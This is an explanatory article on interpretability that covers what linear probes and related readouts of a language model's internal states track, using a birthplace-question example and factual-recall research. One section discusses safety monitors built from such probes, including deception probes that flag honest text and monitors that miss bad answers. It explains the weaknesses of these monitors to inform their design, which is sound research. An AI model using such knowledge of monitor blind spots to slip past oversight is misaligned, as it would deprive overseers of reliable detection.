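# Separating what a question is about from what a language model will answer

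## What a readout of a model's internal state might be tracking

A large language model produces many internal states, each a long list of numbers, as it turns a prompt into an answer. Researchers read those states to learn things that may not be clear from the text of the answer, such as whether the answer is wrong or whether the model is deceiving its user. They usually do this by training a small classifier on states whose labels are already known. Such a classifier can score well for the wrong reason. One trained to pick out wrong answers may instead respond to the subject of the question (models make more errors on some subjects than on others), to the answer the model is about to give, or to the correct answer. These possibilities are hard to tell apart on ordinary questions.

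The correct completion of the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of" is Honolulu, but a model might answer Chicago, a city that often appears next to Obama's name in text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this error as an illustration in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, but they did not record a model making it. In this example, Obama is the *subject* of the question, place of birth is the *relation*, Chicago is the *given answer*, and Honolulu is the *correct answer*. The *topic* is the broader subject matter of a text, which is biography or geography here and could be tax law or deception elsewhere.

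### From the prompt to the next word

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a probability for every token that could come next. If each word of the Obama prompt counts as one token, there are eight. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token starts out as a vector, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the vector at each token the *residual stream*, because it is a running total to which every layer adds its result. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer's update in two steps:

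$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term copies in information from other tokens, and the feedforward term processes the token's own state.

The subscript $\le i$ matters because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens. The state at "Obama" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues "was born in" or "was married in", so a readout at that token cannot depend on which relation comes later. The whole question is first available at the *last position*, the final token "of". The model uses the state there after the top layer to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and produces the first word of the answer.

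Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information persists there unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They also note that different layers can write to different subspaces (separate sets of directions) without interfering. The vector at "of" can therefore hold the subject, the relation and a partly computed answer at the same time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between components across layers and positions. It must carry everything the later layers need, and it also carries much that they may never need. A readout also has many states to choose from, since GPT-3 has 96 layers and an eight-token prompt therefore produces 768 states.

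### Probes, sparse autoencoders and AUROC

A researcher builds a *probe* by collecting states from many prompts, labeling each state and fitting a classifier that predicts the label from the state. Most probes are linear. Their score for a state $x$ is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the probe amounts to one direction $w$ in the space of states. Only the labels tie this direction to a concept. If two properties have identical labels on every training example, the data cannot show which one the probe learned. This problem, called *aliasing*, has been persistent in probes for truth.

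A *sparse autoencoder* does without labels. It is a second network that rewrites a state $z$ as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary and then rebuilds the state from them. Ferrando and colleagues give the standard form:

$$h(z) = \text{ReLU}\big((z - b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \text{SAE}(z) = h(z)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\|z - \text{SAE}(z)\|_2^2 + \alpha\|h(z)\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in $h(z)$, which pushes most entries to zero. Each dictionary entry is a *feature*, whose direction is a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A person or another model names the feature afterwards, often from the texts on which it is most active. Naming can reintroduce confusion, since a feature active on questions about Obama's birthplace might represent Obama, birthplaces or Honolulu.

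Papers mostly grade these readouts by *AUROC*, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case (say, a wrong answer) above a randomly chosen negative one (a right answer). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking tends to run backwards. AUROC measures how well the scores agree with one dataset's labels, but it doesn't show why they agree.

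### Six candidates at the last position

The table shows what a perfect readout of each target would give for the Obama prompt, and whether that value would differ for an otherwise similar model that answers Honolulu.

| Target | Value when the model answers Chicago | Different if the model answers Honolulu? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Barack Obama | No |
| Relation | Place of birth | No |
| Familiarity of the subject | Very high | No |
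| Given answer | Chicago | Yes |
| Correct answer | Honolulu | No |
| Confidence | The probability on Chicago, quite possibly high | Perhaps |

None of the six targets is an error signal on its own. An error is a mismatch between the given answer and the correct one, so a detector needs either both answers or an internal state that already represents the mismatch. The first three targets are properties of the question. They can usefully flag a risky question, but they have the same value whether or not the model answers it correctly.

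Confidence is a different target from correctness, though it comes closer and many people would treat it as a fair stand-in. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports errors that a probe detects from internal states but confidence scores miss. A confidence readout would also miss the error if the model wrongly but confidently answered "Chicago", and would count that answer as safe.

### Why the targets go together

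Ordinary datasets make it hard to tell whether a readout tracks the subject of the question, the correct answer, or the answer the model will give. If a model answers 95% of the questions correctly, its answer matches the correct one on 95% of the rows, so probes for the two train on nearly the same labels. If every question about a person asks for a birthplace, the subject also determines the answer, since the answer to every question about Obama is Honolulu.

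Some of the link between a question's subject and the model's answer is inside the model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) studies relations for which a linear map can take the subject's state to the model's answer. For exactly the relations where this map works well, a readout estimated from subjects in a neutral prompt, without the relation, already ranks the model's own answer highly. The paper favours salience as the explanation, meaning how readily the subject's state evokes the answer. So the state at "Obama" may already favour a particular city, even though it cannot depend on the words "was born", which come later.

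Familiarity correlates with correctness because training text contains more about famous subjects. Cheang and colleagues grouped questions by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views, and LLaMA-3-8B answered 5% correctly in the least-viewed group and 52% in the most-viewed. Confidence also rises with familiarity, because a strongly encoded subject concentrates the output probabilities on a few related names, whether or not the right one is among them.

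In the same experiments, a probe on the last position's state separated correct answers from errors that had little connection to the subject with an AUROC of 0.93. Page views alone, which require no access to the model, reached 0.87. The second comparison used *associated hallucinations*, wrong answers that the model draws from strong learned associations with the subject, as in the Chicago case. The probe fell to 0.69 and page views to 0.48. The first comparison alone could therefore have made the probe look like a truth detector. The score of 0.69 suggests that the state holds something beyond familiarity, but too little to rely on.

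Like familiarity, a question's topic can predict whether the model will answer correctly. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 34% of abstract algebra questions right and 68% of anatomy questions, both from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. In an equal mix of the two topics, anatomy supplies about 67% of the correct answers and 33% of the wrong ones. A score that only distinguishes anatomy from algebra would therefore predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.67, even though it contains no information about any individual answer.

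### Why the user of a monitor needs to know

Google has added probes, which are readouts of this kind, to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes for detecting people who use a model for hacking. These probes were trained on labels from a language model acting as judge, so they may have learned whatever cues the judge relied on. The paper leaves open how well they transfer to other deployed systems.

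A monitor that tracks the topic raises false alarms on honest text about suspicious themes and misses bad answers to innocuous questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two published deception probes on material that was honest by construction, including open sarcasm and requests to translate someone else's deceptive line, and the probes often flagged it. The Obama question has no suspicious wording and a famous subject, so a monitor that actually tracks topic or familiarity will give the bad answer, Chicago, a good score. Missing a bad answer is probably worse than raising a false alarm, because users take the good score as reassurance.

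A readout of how familiar the model is with a question's subject is still a reasonable way to decide which questions to send to a search engine. Its user has to know, though, that a high score for Obama is no evidence that the model will answer "Honolulu" when asked where he was born.

### Decodable, tracked, used

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, argues that the main difficulty in establishing which target a readout has comes from how researchers build probes. They train the model first and then train the probe separately on the model's frozen states, so the model's own task plays no part in the probe's score. The score shows that the states and the property are correlated, but not whether the model uses the property. Belinkov also warns that a dataset is an imperfect proxy for the task it is supposed to represent. Together, these points separate three claims,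 each of which requires more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that a property is *decodable*, meaning that some classifier can recover it from the state, on data like its training data. For a linear probe, this means that a flat boundary separates the states that have the property from those that do not. This standard is easy to meet. Belinkov's survey cites studies in which probes extracted significant information even from networks with random weights. It also describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues held a linguistic property constant throughout a model's training data, so that the model had no use for it, and probes could still learn to predict it.

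A stronger claim is that the probe's score *tracks* the property, which requires the score to keep following the property in new data where the correlations found in the training data have changed. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that spurious correlations are easy to find because states have so many dimensions. They recommend testing on data that differ from the training set in ways that matter for the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports results for probes meant to detect whether a model is treating a prompt as a test. One direction scored 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark but below chance on a collection of user conversations, and its median over four datasets was 0.485. In the Obama case, a fair test would compare right and wrong answers to birthplace questions about equally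 famous people.

Testing the third claim, that the model *uses* the information, requires an *intervention*, which means changing the state and checking whether the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested this in small models trained on nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, the distance between brackets and the most recent bracket still open. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but cutting the attention link to the open bracket made performance collapse. Belinkov reports mixed results for language models. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust states, and the model got better at agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read very well, and performance did not necessarily drop much. Inspecting the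 probe is not enough to establish use either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a true/false probe down into dictionary features and found that the features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones the model relies on.

The three claims do not strictly build on one another, because a model can use information that a probe mostly fails to find. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping middle-layer states changed the model's count, though probes recovered little about the count from those states. Probes could easily decode the count from final-layer states, but swapping them had no effect.

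Which claim a person needs depends on the job. The second can be enough for a monitor, and Sharkey and colleagues accept that a merely correlated signal is sometimes good enough, provided that the correlation holds where the monitor will run. Explaining or repairing an error requires the third, and even a successful intervention can be ambiguous. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They add that other parts of a network sometimes compensate for damage, which can hide a component's importance. Suppose that changing the state at "of" changes the model's answer from Chicago to Honolulu. The change may have replaced the answer directly, or it may have strengthened the relation "born in" relative to everything else the model associates with Obama. We can't tell which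 from the new output alone.

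## How a model gets from a subject to an answer

A transformer gathers facts about Obama at the tokens of his name and produces its answer at the end of the prompt. The information available to a readout therefore depends on which token it reads and how much has already moved from the name to the end. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of this route. In this account, early layers store many facts about the subject at the last token of its name. Information about the relation then reaches the last position in the prompt, where attention extracts one fact that fits the relation from the subject's representation.

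Geva and colleagues worked with GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both models are now outdated, but later studies have continued to test the three steps and reuse the methods. The team ran about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Because the model's answer and the correct answer were identical on every prompt, the experiments trace how a model produces a correct answer but can't show which of the two answers any internal state represents.

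### Loading the subject token

To see what the subject's state contained, the team applied the model's output step to it early, which turns the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For "Joe Montana", an American football player, GPT-J's top-scoring tokens at layer 22 included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". The team then measured the share of each subject's top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, leaving out common words. This share, the *attributes rate*, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's starting vectors, before any layer had acted, the rate was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

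Feedforward updates load most of the subject's attributes. Cancelling ten consecutive early feedforward updates in GPT-2 lowered the attributes rate by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. The attributes rate is a loose measure because a token counts if it occurs in a paragraph about the subject, whatever that paragraph says, so both Chicago and Honolulu would count for Obama.

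In the Obama prompt, the relation comes after the subject. Attention never reaches later tokens, so no layer at "Obama" can use the relation. The model therefore loads general facts about Obama, since the rest of the prompt could concern his birthplace, his wife or his party. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the state at "Merkel" can already depend on it.

### Cutting the paths to the last position

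Only attention moves information between tokens, so Geva and colleagues could find the route by blocking attention and watching the answer suffer. They called the method *attention knockout*. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel, and each head assigns a weight to every token it may read from. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$ the weights are

$$A^{\ell,j} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^{\ell,j}(K^{\ell,j})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d/H}} + M^{\ell,j}\right)$$

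The entry $A_{rc}$ is the weight that token $r$ gives to token $c$. The head computes $Q$ and $K$ from the tokens' states, $d$ is the length of a state and $H$ is the number of heads. The mask $M$ is normally $-\infty$ wherever $c$ comes after $r$ and zero elsewhere. Softmax turns $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly zero, which is how the model keeps a token from reading ahead. Knockout blocks one more pair:

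$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

If $r$ is the last position and $c$ is a subject token, the last position can't take information directly from that token in that layer. It could still do so in the next layer, so the team blocked the connection in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the last position's access to the subject tokens cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. So the last position takes in the relation first and the subject later. Part of these drops occurs because GPT-style models perform worse whenever the last position loses access to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. When the first token was left unblocked,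 the largest drop for subject tokens was 40%. For the relation tokens in GPT-J, a steady loss of about 20% across layers 5 to 20 shrank to less than 5%. The relation's effect still peaked before the subject's, but its size is much less certain.

Knockout shows where critical information travels but not what it is. The team therefore converted each attention update at the last position into vocabulary scores and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. It did in at least one layer for 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 77% in GPT-J. When the team blocked the subject tokens in GPT-2, the figure fell to 30%.

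When the heads extracted the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads were selecting one fact from many in a state that did not mark it as the answer. In 30% of GPT-2's extraction events, the weights of at least one head already paired a token of the subject's name with the answer. Some of the model's information about a subject may therefore be added on the way to the last position, where a readout at the subject token would miss it.

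### Facts that the question did not ask for

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a messier process than the three-step account, which suggests that attention fetches only the fact the relation calls for. They studied Pythia-2.8b, another small model of that period, using 106 prompts covering ten relations. Because the residual stream is a running total, a candidate answer's final score is, apart from a rescaling, a sum of contributions from individual components. An attention head's contribution is itself a sum over the tokens it reads, so the researchers could split it into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

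The researchers called a head a *subject head* for a given relation if, on average, the subject tokens accounted for more than ten times as much of its contribution to the correct answer as the relation tokens did. A *relation head* has the opposite ratio, and *mixed heads* fall in between. Relation heads raise the scores of many possible answers of the right type, such as a whole list of countries, largely regardless of the subject. The feedforward layers at the last position do much the same. Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feedforward layers 30%, excluding several components that lower that score.

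Subject heads often ignore the question. One head in layer 22 attends strongly to Michael Jordan's name whatever relation follows, and the top tokens it reads from his state are "basketball" and "NBA". So when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", "basketball" still gets a boost at the last position. Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads *misfire*. The model can still reach the right answer because a different subject head reads "USA" from the same name, and the relation heads raise countries in general. In simplified form:

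| Component | USA | France | basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head for sport | – | – | raised |
| Subject head for country | raised | – | – |
| Relation heads and feedforward layers | raised | raised | – |
| Support from both sides | yes | no | no |

Only the sum of the rows favours USA. Answers that fit only one side can still rank highly. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia's top answer was France, followed by Belgium, a country unconnected to the tower, and then Paris, which is the tower's city but not a country.

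When misfiring occurs, a probe that detects "basketball" at the last position would be right about the model's state but wrong about its answer. If all the probe's training questions asked for athletes' sports, this would be another case of aliasing. Adding up can also cause errors. Chicago, for example, is a city and is strongly associated with Obama, so it could gain support on both counts.

The division into head types may not hold in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head favored "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. Earlier attention had already copied facts from the name to the word "sport", and when the researchers blocked that attention, the head no longer favored the right sport. A token after the subject can therefore also hold facts about the subject. Each of the four mechanisms also matters more for some relations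 than for others. Removing the direct contribution of subject heads raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 17% on questions about sports, but by 250% on questions about which country a landmark is in.

### Reading an answer with one linear map

If the subject's state already contains the facts, a simple function might be enough to read one of them out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this for 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J. Let $s$ be the state at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and let $o$ be the top-layer state from which the model produces the answer. For a fixed relation, the model computes $o = F(s)$, where $F$ covers everything that the layers in between do. Near a particular subject $s_0$, calculus gives a straight-line approximation:

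$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0), \qquad W = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_0}$$

Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and the constant terms over eight example subjects. The resulting slope was too shallow in practice, so they multiplied it by a factor $\beta > 1$, which gave

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

LRE stands for *linear relational embedding*. The subscript $r$ marks the terms that depend on the relation, so each relation, such as birthplace or spouse, has its own map. The researchers scored each map by its *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which it predicts the same first token as the full model.

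For 48% of the relations, the map's answers matched GPT-J's on more than half of the subjects. The same method did poorly on the name's starting vector, so it depends on the information that early layers add. It also failed badly on some relations that the model handles well. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers for more than 6% of them. The researchers suspect that the range of possible names is too large for the model to encode linearly in one layer. Researchers can also invert a map that works to find an edit to the state at "Miles Davis" that makes the model complete "plays the" with "guitar" rather than "trumpet". These edits tended to succeed for the same relations on which the maps were faithful, which is evidence that the model uses the information the maps extract.

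The gap between relations persists in a newer model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* reports that maps fitted on OLMo-3-7B matched the model's answers for 87.5% of capital cities and 7.5% of people's fathers. The paper's relation-free readout, taken from the prompt "is known for", predicted much of this variation, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. Some relations did better than the readout predicted because they have few possible answers. For example, hardly any name is known for its gender, but a map for gender only has to choose between two answers.

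Hernandez and colleagues also took facts that GPT-J normally got right and wrote prompts to elicit a false answer, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then leaving a third statement unfinished. On 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in its top three 71% of the time. This is good evidence that a readout at "England" can give the correct answer while the model outputs something else. But the test was a favourable case, because the model demonstrably knew each fact and the falsehood came from the prompt. The map might not favour Honolulu in a model that answers Chicago unprompted.

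### The circuit in newer models

The three steps have held up only partly in models from 2024 onwards. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the loading step in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 correctly completed prompts for each. They copied the subject's state from one layer into every higher layer and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Early loading therefore also occurs in these newer models. However, most of the prompts named the relation before the subject, so the model may have been loading one particular fact into the subject's state rather than a general stock of facts about the subject.

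The same experiments count against the idea that a fact sits in one layer. Recall usually needed several layers, though 33% of the paths in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one in between. For about four facts in five, Hochman and colleagues also found a second, deeper set of layers that could do the same job, but it is unclear whether the models use it without intervention. They could decode the subject's full name from states along the main paths for only 13% of multi-token names in Llama and 9% in Qwen. A state can thus support the right answer even when this decoding method cannot recover the subject's name from it.

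*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) provides the clearest recent test of the order in which information reaches the last position. Agarwal swapped states between prompts in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. Suppose one prompt is about the capital of France and another is about the language of Japan. The swap would copy the last position's state from the Japan prompt into the France prompt. At the most effective middle layer, between 79% and 86% of such swaps yielded answers like "French", which combine the new relation with the old subject. At most 11% yielded the other prompt's answer, which in this example is "Japanese". The last position therefore held the relation in usable form before it held the answer, which began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers later.

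Agarwal's swaps show that the answer depends on the state at the subject token until the late layers. In early and middle layers, replacing that state changed the answer to match the new subject 90% to 100% of the time, while replacing the state at the last position did so only about 2% of the time. In late layers the pattern reversed, and swaps at the subject token rarely changed the answer. A probe might still decode the subject at that token in a late layer, even though the state there has little influence on the answer.

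Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used probes to study the relation in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. A linear probe on the attention heads' output just before the answer picked the right relation out of five about 90% of the time. With only the part of that output that came from the subject token, it was right about 65% of the time, far above the 20% expected from guessing. The setup favored the subject token, because the surrounding text came before the subject in the prompts.

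The order is less strict in other models. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the knockout experiments on three multilingual models. Subject information again moved late in all three, but tokens other than the subject mattered throughout the layers, and in two of the models their influence peaked both early and late. Feedforward layers also did much of the extraction in the two models with a GPT-like design. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked models which continent a country is in and tried to separate the request from the retrieved content at the end of the question. In Qwen, the request began to steer later computation while the content was still forming. In a paired version of the task, the two effects partly overlapped in Gemma, and the request had no sustained window of influence in Llama.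 Evidence from many models now supports early loading and the late arrival of the subject, but the exact sequence at the last position seems to vary by model. All of these tests used open models of 9 billion parameters or fewer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how features contribute to one another and to the output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first represented Texas internally, though that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers could both see and manipulate this step. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model then arrived at Austin from two ideas, Texas and "say a capital". The second resembles the relation heads in Pythia,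 which promote a whole class of answers rather than a particular one.

In the Dallas example, a readout might also be tracking Texas, which is neither the subject nor the answer. In questions about the capital of a city's state, the state is Texas exactly when the answer is Austin, so a probe trained on such questions to detect the answer "Austin" could be detecting Texas instead. It would then also respond to a question about the governor of the state containing Dallas, where Austin is not the answer.

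### What a probe at the subject token can and cannot know

A probe at "Obama" can identify the subject, how much the model has stored about it and which facts the model produces most readily. Hernandez and colleagues supply the other half of the question, the relation, by using a separate map for each one. With the relation supplied, a readout at this token can often recover the model's likely answer, and sometimes the true answer when the model is about to give a false one. Even then, it rarely recovers the answer when the relation is a person's father or a company's chief executive.

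The state at "Obama" is the same for every question that begins with "Barack Obama", because the relation comes later. Any probe on that state, linear or not, must therefore give all these questions the same score, regardless of how much training data it has. If the model answers some of them correctly and others wrongly, the probe's AUROC within that group is exactly 0.5. The probe can still score well on a dataset with many subjects by tracking how familiar the subjects are.

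The probe also cannot detect instructions that come after the name, such as a request to answer falsely, or information the model adds later from the weights of attention heads or from the feedforward layers at the last position. In the Obama prompt, it could show at most that Honolulu and Chicago are both closely associated with him.

These limits depend on word order. In "The city where Barack Obama was born is", the state at "Obama" can reflect the whole question, so a probe there might detect an answer the model has actually begun to compute. A dataset that mixes the two orders will blur this difference, so a result for "the subject token" means little unless we know which words came first.

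## When the answer becomes readable

When a question names its subject before its relation, the answer reaches the last position only in the middle or upper layers, so a probe at that position cannot detect it in earlier layers. If the probe seems to predict the answer there, it is probably picking up the subject or the wording of the question. It is even harder to tell when the answer becomes readable in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might settle on an answer before the first word of its reasoning or only near the end, and the text may mention several other candidates.

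### Answer centroids

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured where the answer appears within a single pass through the network, using 2,256 facts from the public database Wikidata. These facts share only 62 answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Many subjects therefore have the same answer, and one answer can fit several relations. "Argentina", for example, can be a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin. Rana tested four open-weight models: Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-1B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Gemma 2-9B. They answered between 48% and 67% of the questions correctly, so the given answer differs from the correct answer often enough to distinguish the two.

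At each layer, Rana took the last position's state for every question that a model answered in the same way and averaged these states:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q$$

Here $a$ is an answer such as Argentina, $Q_a$ is the set of questions that the model answered with $a$, and $h_q$ is the state for question $q$. The average $c_a$ is the *answer centroid*. A question that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" counts towards the centroid for Chile.

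Rana read the answer to a new question by finding the centroid nearest to the question's state, among the centroids for answers of the same kind, such as the 24 countries. Before measuring distances, Rana rescaled the 128 main directions of variation to equal size, because a few very large ones would otherwise determine every result. The centroids came from one half of the subjects and the test questions from the other half, so the method could not succeed by matching a test question to a subject used to build the centroids.

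In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the nearest centroid matched the model's answer for 32% of the test questions at layer 14 and for 71% at layer 15. Rana calls layer 15 the *onset layer*, meaning the first layer where the match rate is at least halfway from chance to its peak. All four models had an onset layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network.

Some answers can be guessed from the question's text. A Japanese-sounding name, for example, hints at a country. Rana measured this by replacing the model's state with a vector built only from the question's spelling, which matched the right centroid for 11% to 18% of questions. The 32% match rate at layer 14 is higher, but the rate doesn't grow in the layers leading up to the jump. Rana suggests that this early signal may come from information the model associates with the subject's name before it retrieves the fact. A probe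 trained below the onset layer could therefore be right about a third of the time while tracking little more than the subject.

The onset is sharper for some kinds of answer than for others. The jump was 7 to 19 percentage points for sports, compared with 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages. States also kept moving closer to their centroids for about ten more layers, so they converge more gradually than the jump suggests.

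### Why the centroids follow the given answer

The questions used to build a centroid might share more than their answer, so Rana varied what else they shared and measured the match rate again at 90% of the network's depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids built from one relation had a 91% match rate on questions from other relations, compared with 94% for ordinary centroids. A centroid for Argentina built from questions about people also identifies Argentina in questions about towns and films, which would not happen if it represented citizenship or people. Centroids built from plainly worded questions had the same 94% match rate on casual rewordings.

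All questions answered with "Argentina" also share an output word. To check whether this explained the result, Rana removed each state's components along the output directions of all 62 answer names, and the rate stayed at 94%. The result therefore doesn't depend on those components, but it could still reflect a plan to say "Argentina", because a plan that forms in the middle layers need not lie along the output directions. Rana acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish such a plan from a representation of the country.

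To compare the given answer with the correct one, Rana built a second set of centroids that grouped questions by their correct answers. These identified the correct answer much less often than the ordinary centroids identified the given one:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model answers correctly | 63% | 58% | 67% | 48% |
| Onset layer | 15 of 32 | 20 of 28 | 26 of 42 | 10 of 16 |
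| Match with the given answer, one layer before onset | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Match with the given answer, at onset | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Match with the given answer, at 90% depth | 94% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| The same, with centroids from other relations | 91% | 85% | 90% | 76% |
| Match with the correct answer, at 90% depth | 75% | 65% | 73% | 61% |

A state that held only the model's given answer would still match the correct answer whenever the model was right. That accounts for most of the bottom row. The remaining 6 to 13 points may come from a trace of the correct answer in questions the model gets wrong, although the accuracy and match figures come from slightly different sets of questions.

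Disagreements between models support the same conclusion. When two models answered a question differently, each model's state was closer to its centroid for its own answer than to its centroid for the other model's answer in 66% to 88% of cases. So if a model answers "Chicago" to the Obama question, we should expect its state at "of" to be near its states for other people it places in Chicago. A probe that reads "Chicago" there would be working properly, but we couldn't use its output to tell whether Chicago is right.

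### Moving a state from one answer to another

Rana tested whether the models use the centroids by moving the states of wrongly answered questions:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

The model then continued from the moved state $h'$. At 90% depth, it gave the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Random moves of the same length often changed the reply but gave the right answer only 2% to 4% of the time. Moving a state towards a third, randomly chosen answer produced that answer 82% to 95% of the time, so the effect was not specific to correct answers.

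The high figures for late moves are weaker evidence than they look, because at 90% depth the moves are 42% to 49% as long as the state and few layers remain, so the moves could directly produce the answer. Rana concedes this and relies more on the failure of random moves and on the contrast around the onset. Before the onset, moves corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. To check whether these moves were too small, Rana enlarged them in Llama-3.2-1B. A move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the onset layer. Before that layer, a move of the same size corrected at most 2%, and even a move of 44% corrected at most 4%. This is good evidence that the onset matters for how the model produces its answer, as well as for what the readout can detect.

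### Near misses

The position of a wrongly answered question also shows how close the model came to the right answer. Rana calls a wrong answer a *near miss* if the model picks the right option in at least three of four orderings when the same question is asked as multiple choice. For example, a model might answer Chicago but reliably pick Honolulu from a list. Near misses made up between 52% and 60% of wrong answers in the three larger models, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B.

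At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state for near misses, and the fourth to eighth nearest for other errors. This rank separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. The right answer's rank in the model's final output did about as well (0.77 to 0.82), and the model's confidence in its reply did worse (0.49 to 0.66). Both ranks require knowing the right answer in advance, so neither could serve as a monitor. But they show that when a wrong answer dominates the state, the right one can be a close second.

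All of this comes from short questions with a closed set of answers, in models of at most 9 billion parameters.

### Choosing an option, then its letter

Researchers often use multiple choice because a letter is easy to label, but the letter is also one more thing a probe might detect. Suppose the options for Obama's birthplace are (A) Chicago and (B) Honolulu. A probe that detects the answer might respond to Honolulu, to the second place in the list, or to the letter B. In ordinary prompts the second option is always B, so the last two can't be told apart.

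Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes to identify the winning option in four-option school science questions from the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They probed the line break after the last option and the tokens "Answer: (" that follow. On ordinary prompts, the winner became readable at the line break in the middle layers, but near the answer only in late layers. They then shuffled the letters, kept the options in order, and applied the same probes without retraining. Probes at the line break still identified the winning option's place in the list but not its new letter, while probes near the answer identified the new letter but not the place. The models seem to select an option as soon as they have read the list and to *bind* it to a letter shortly before answering.

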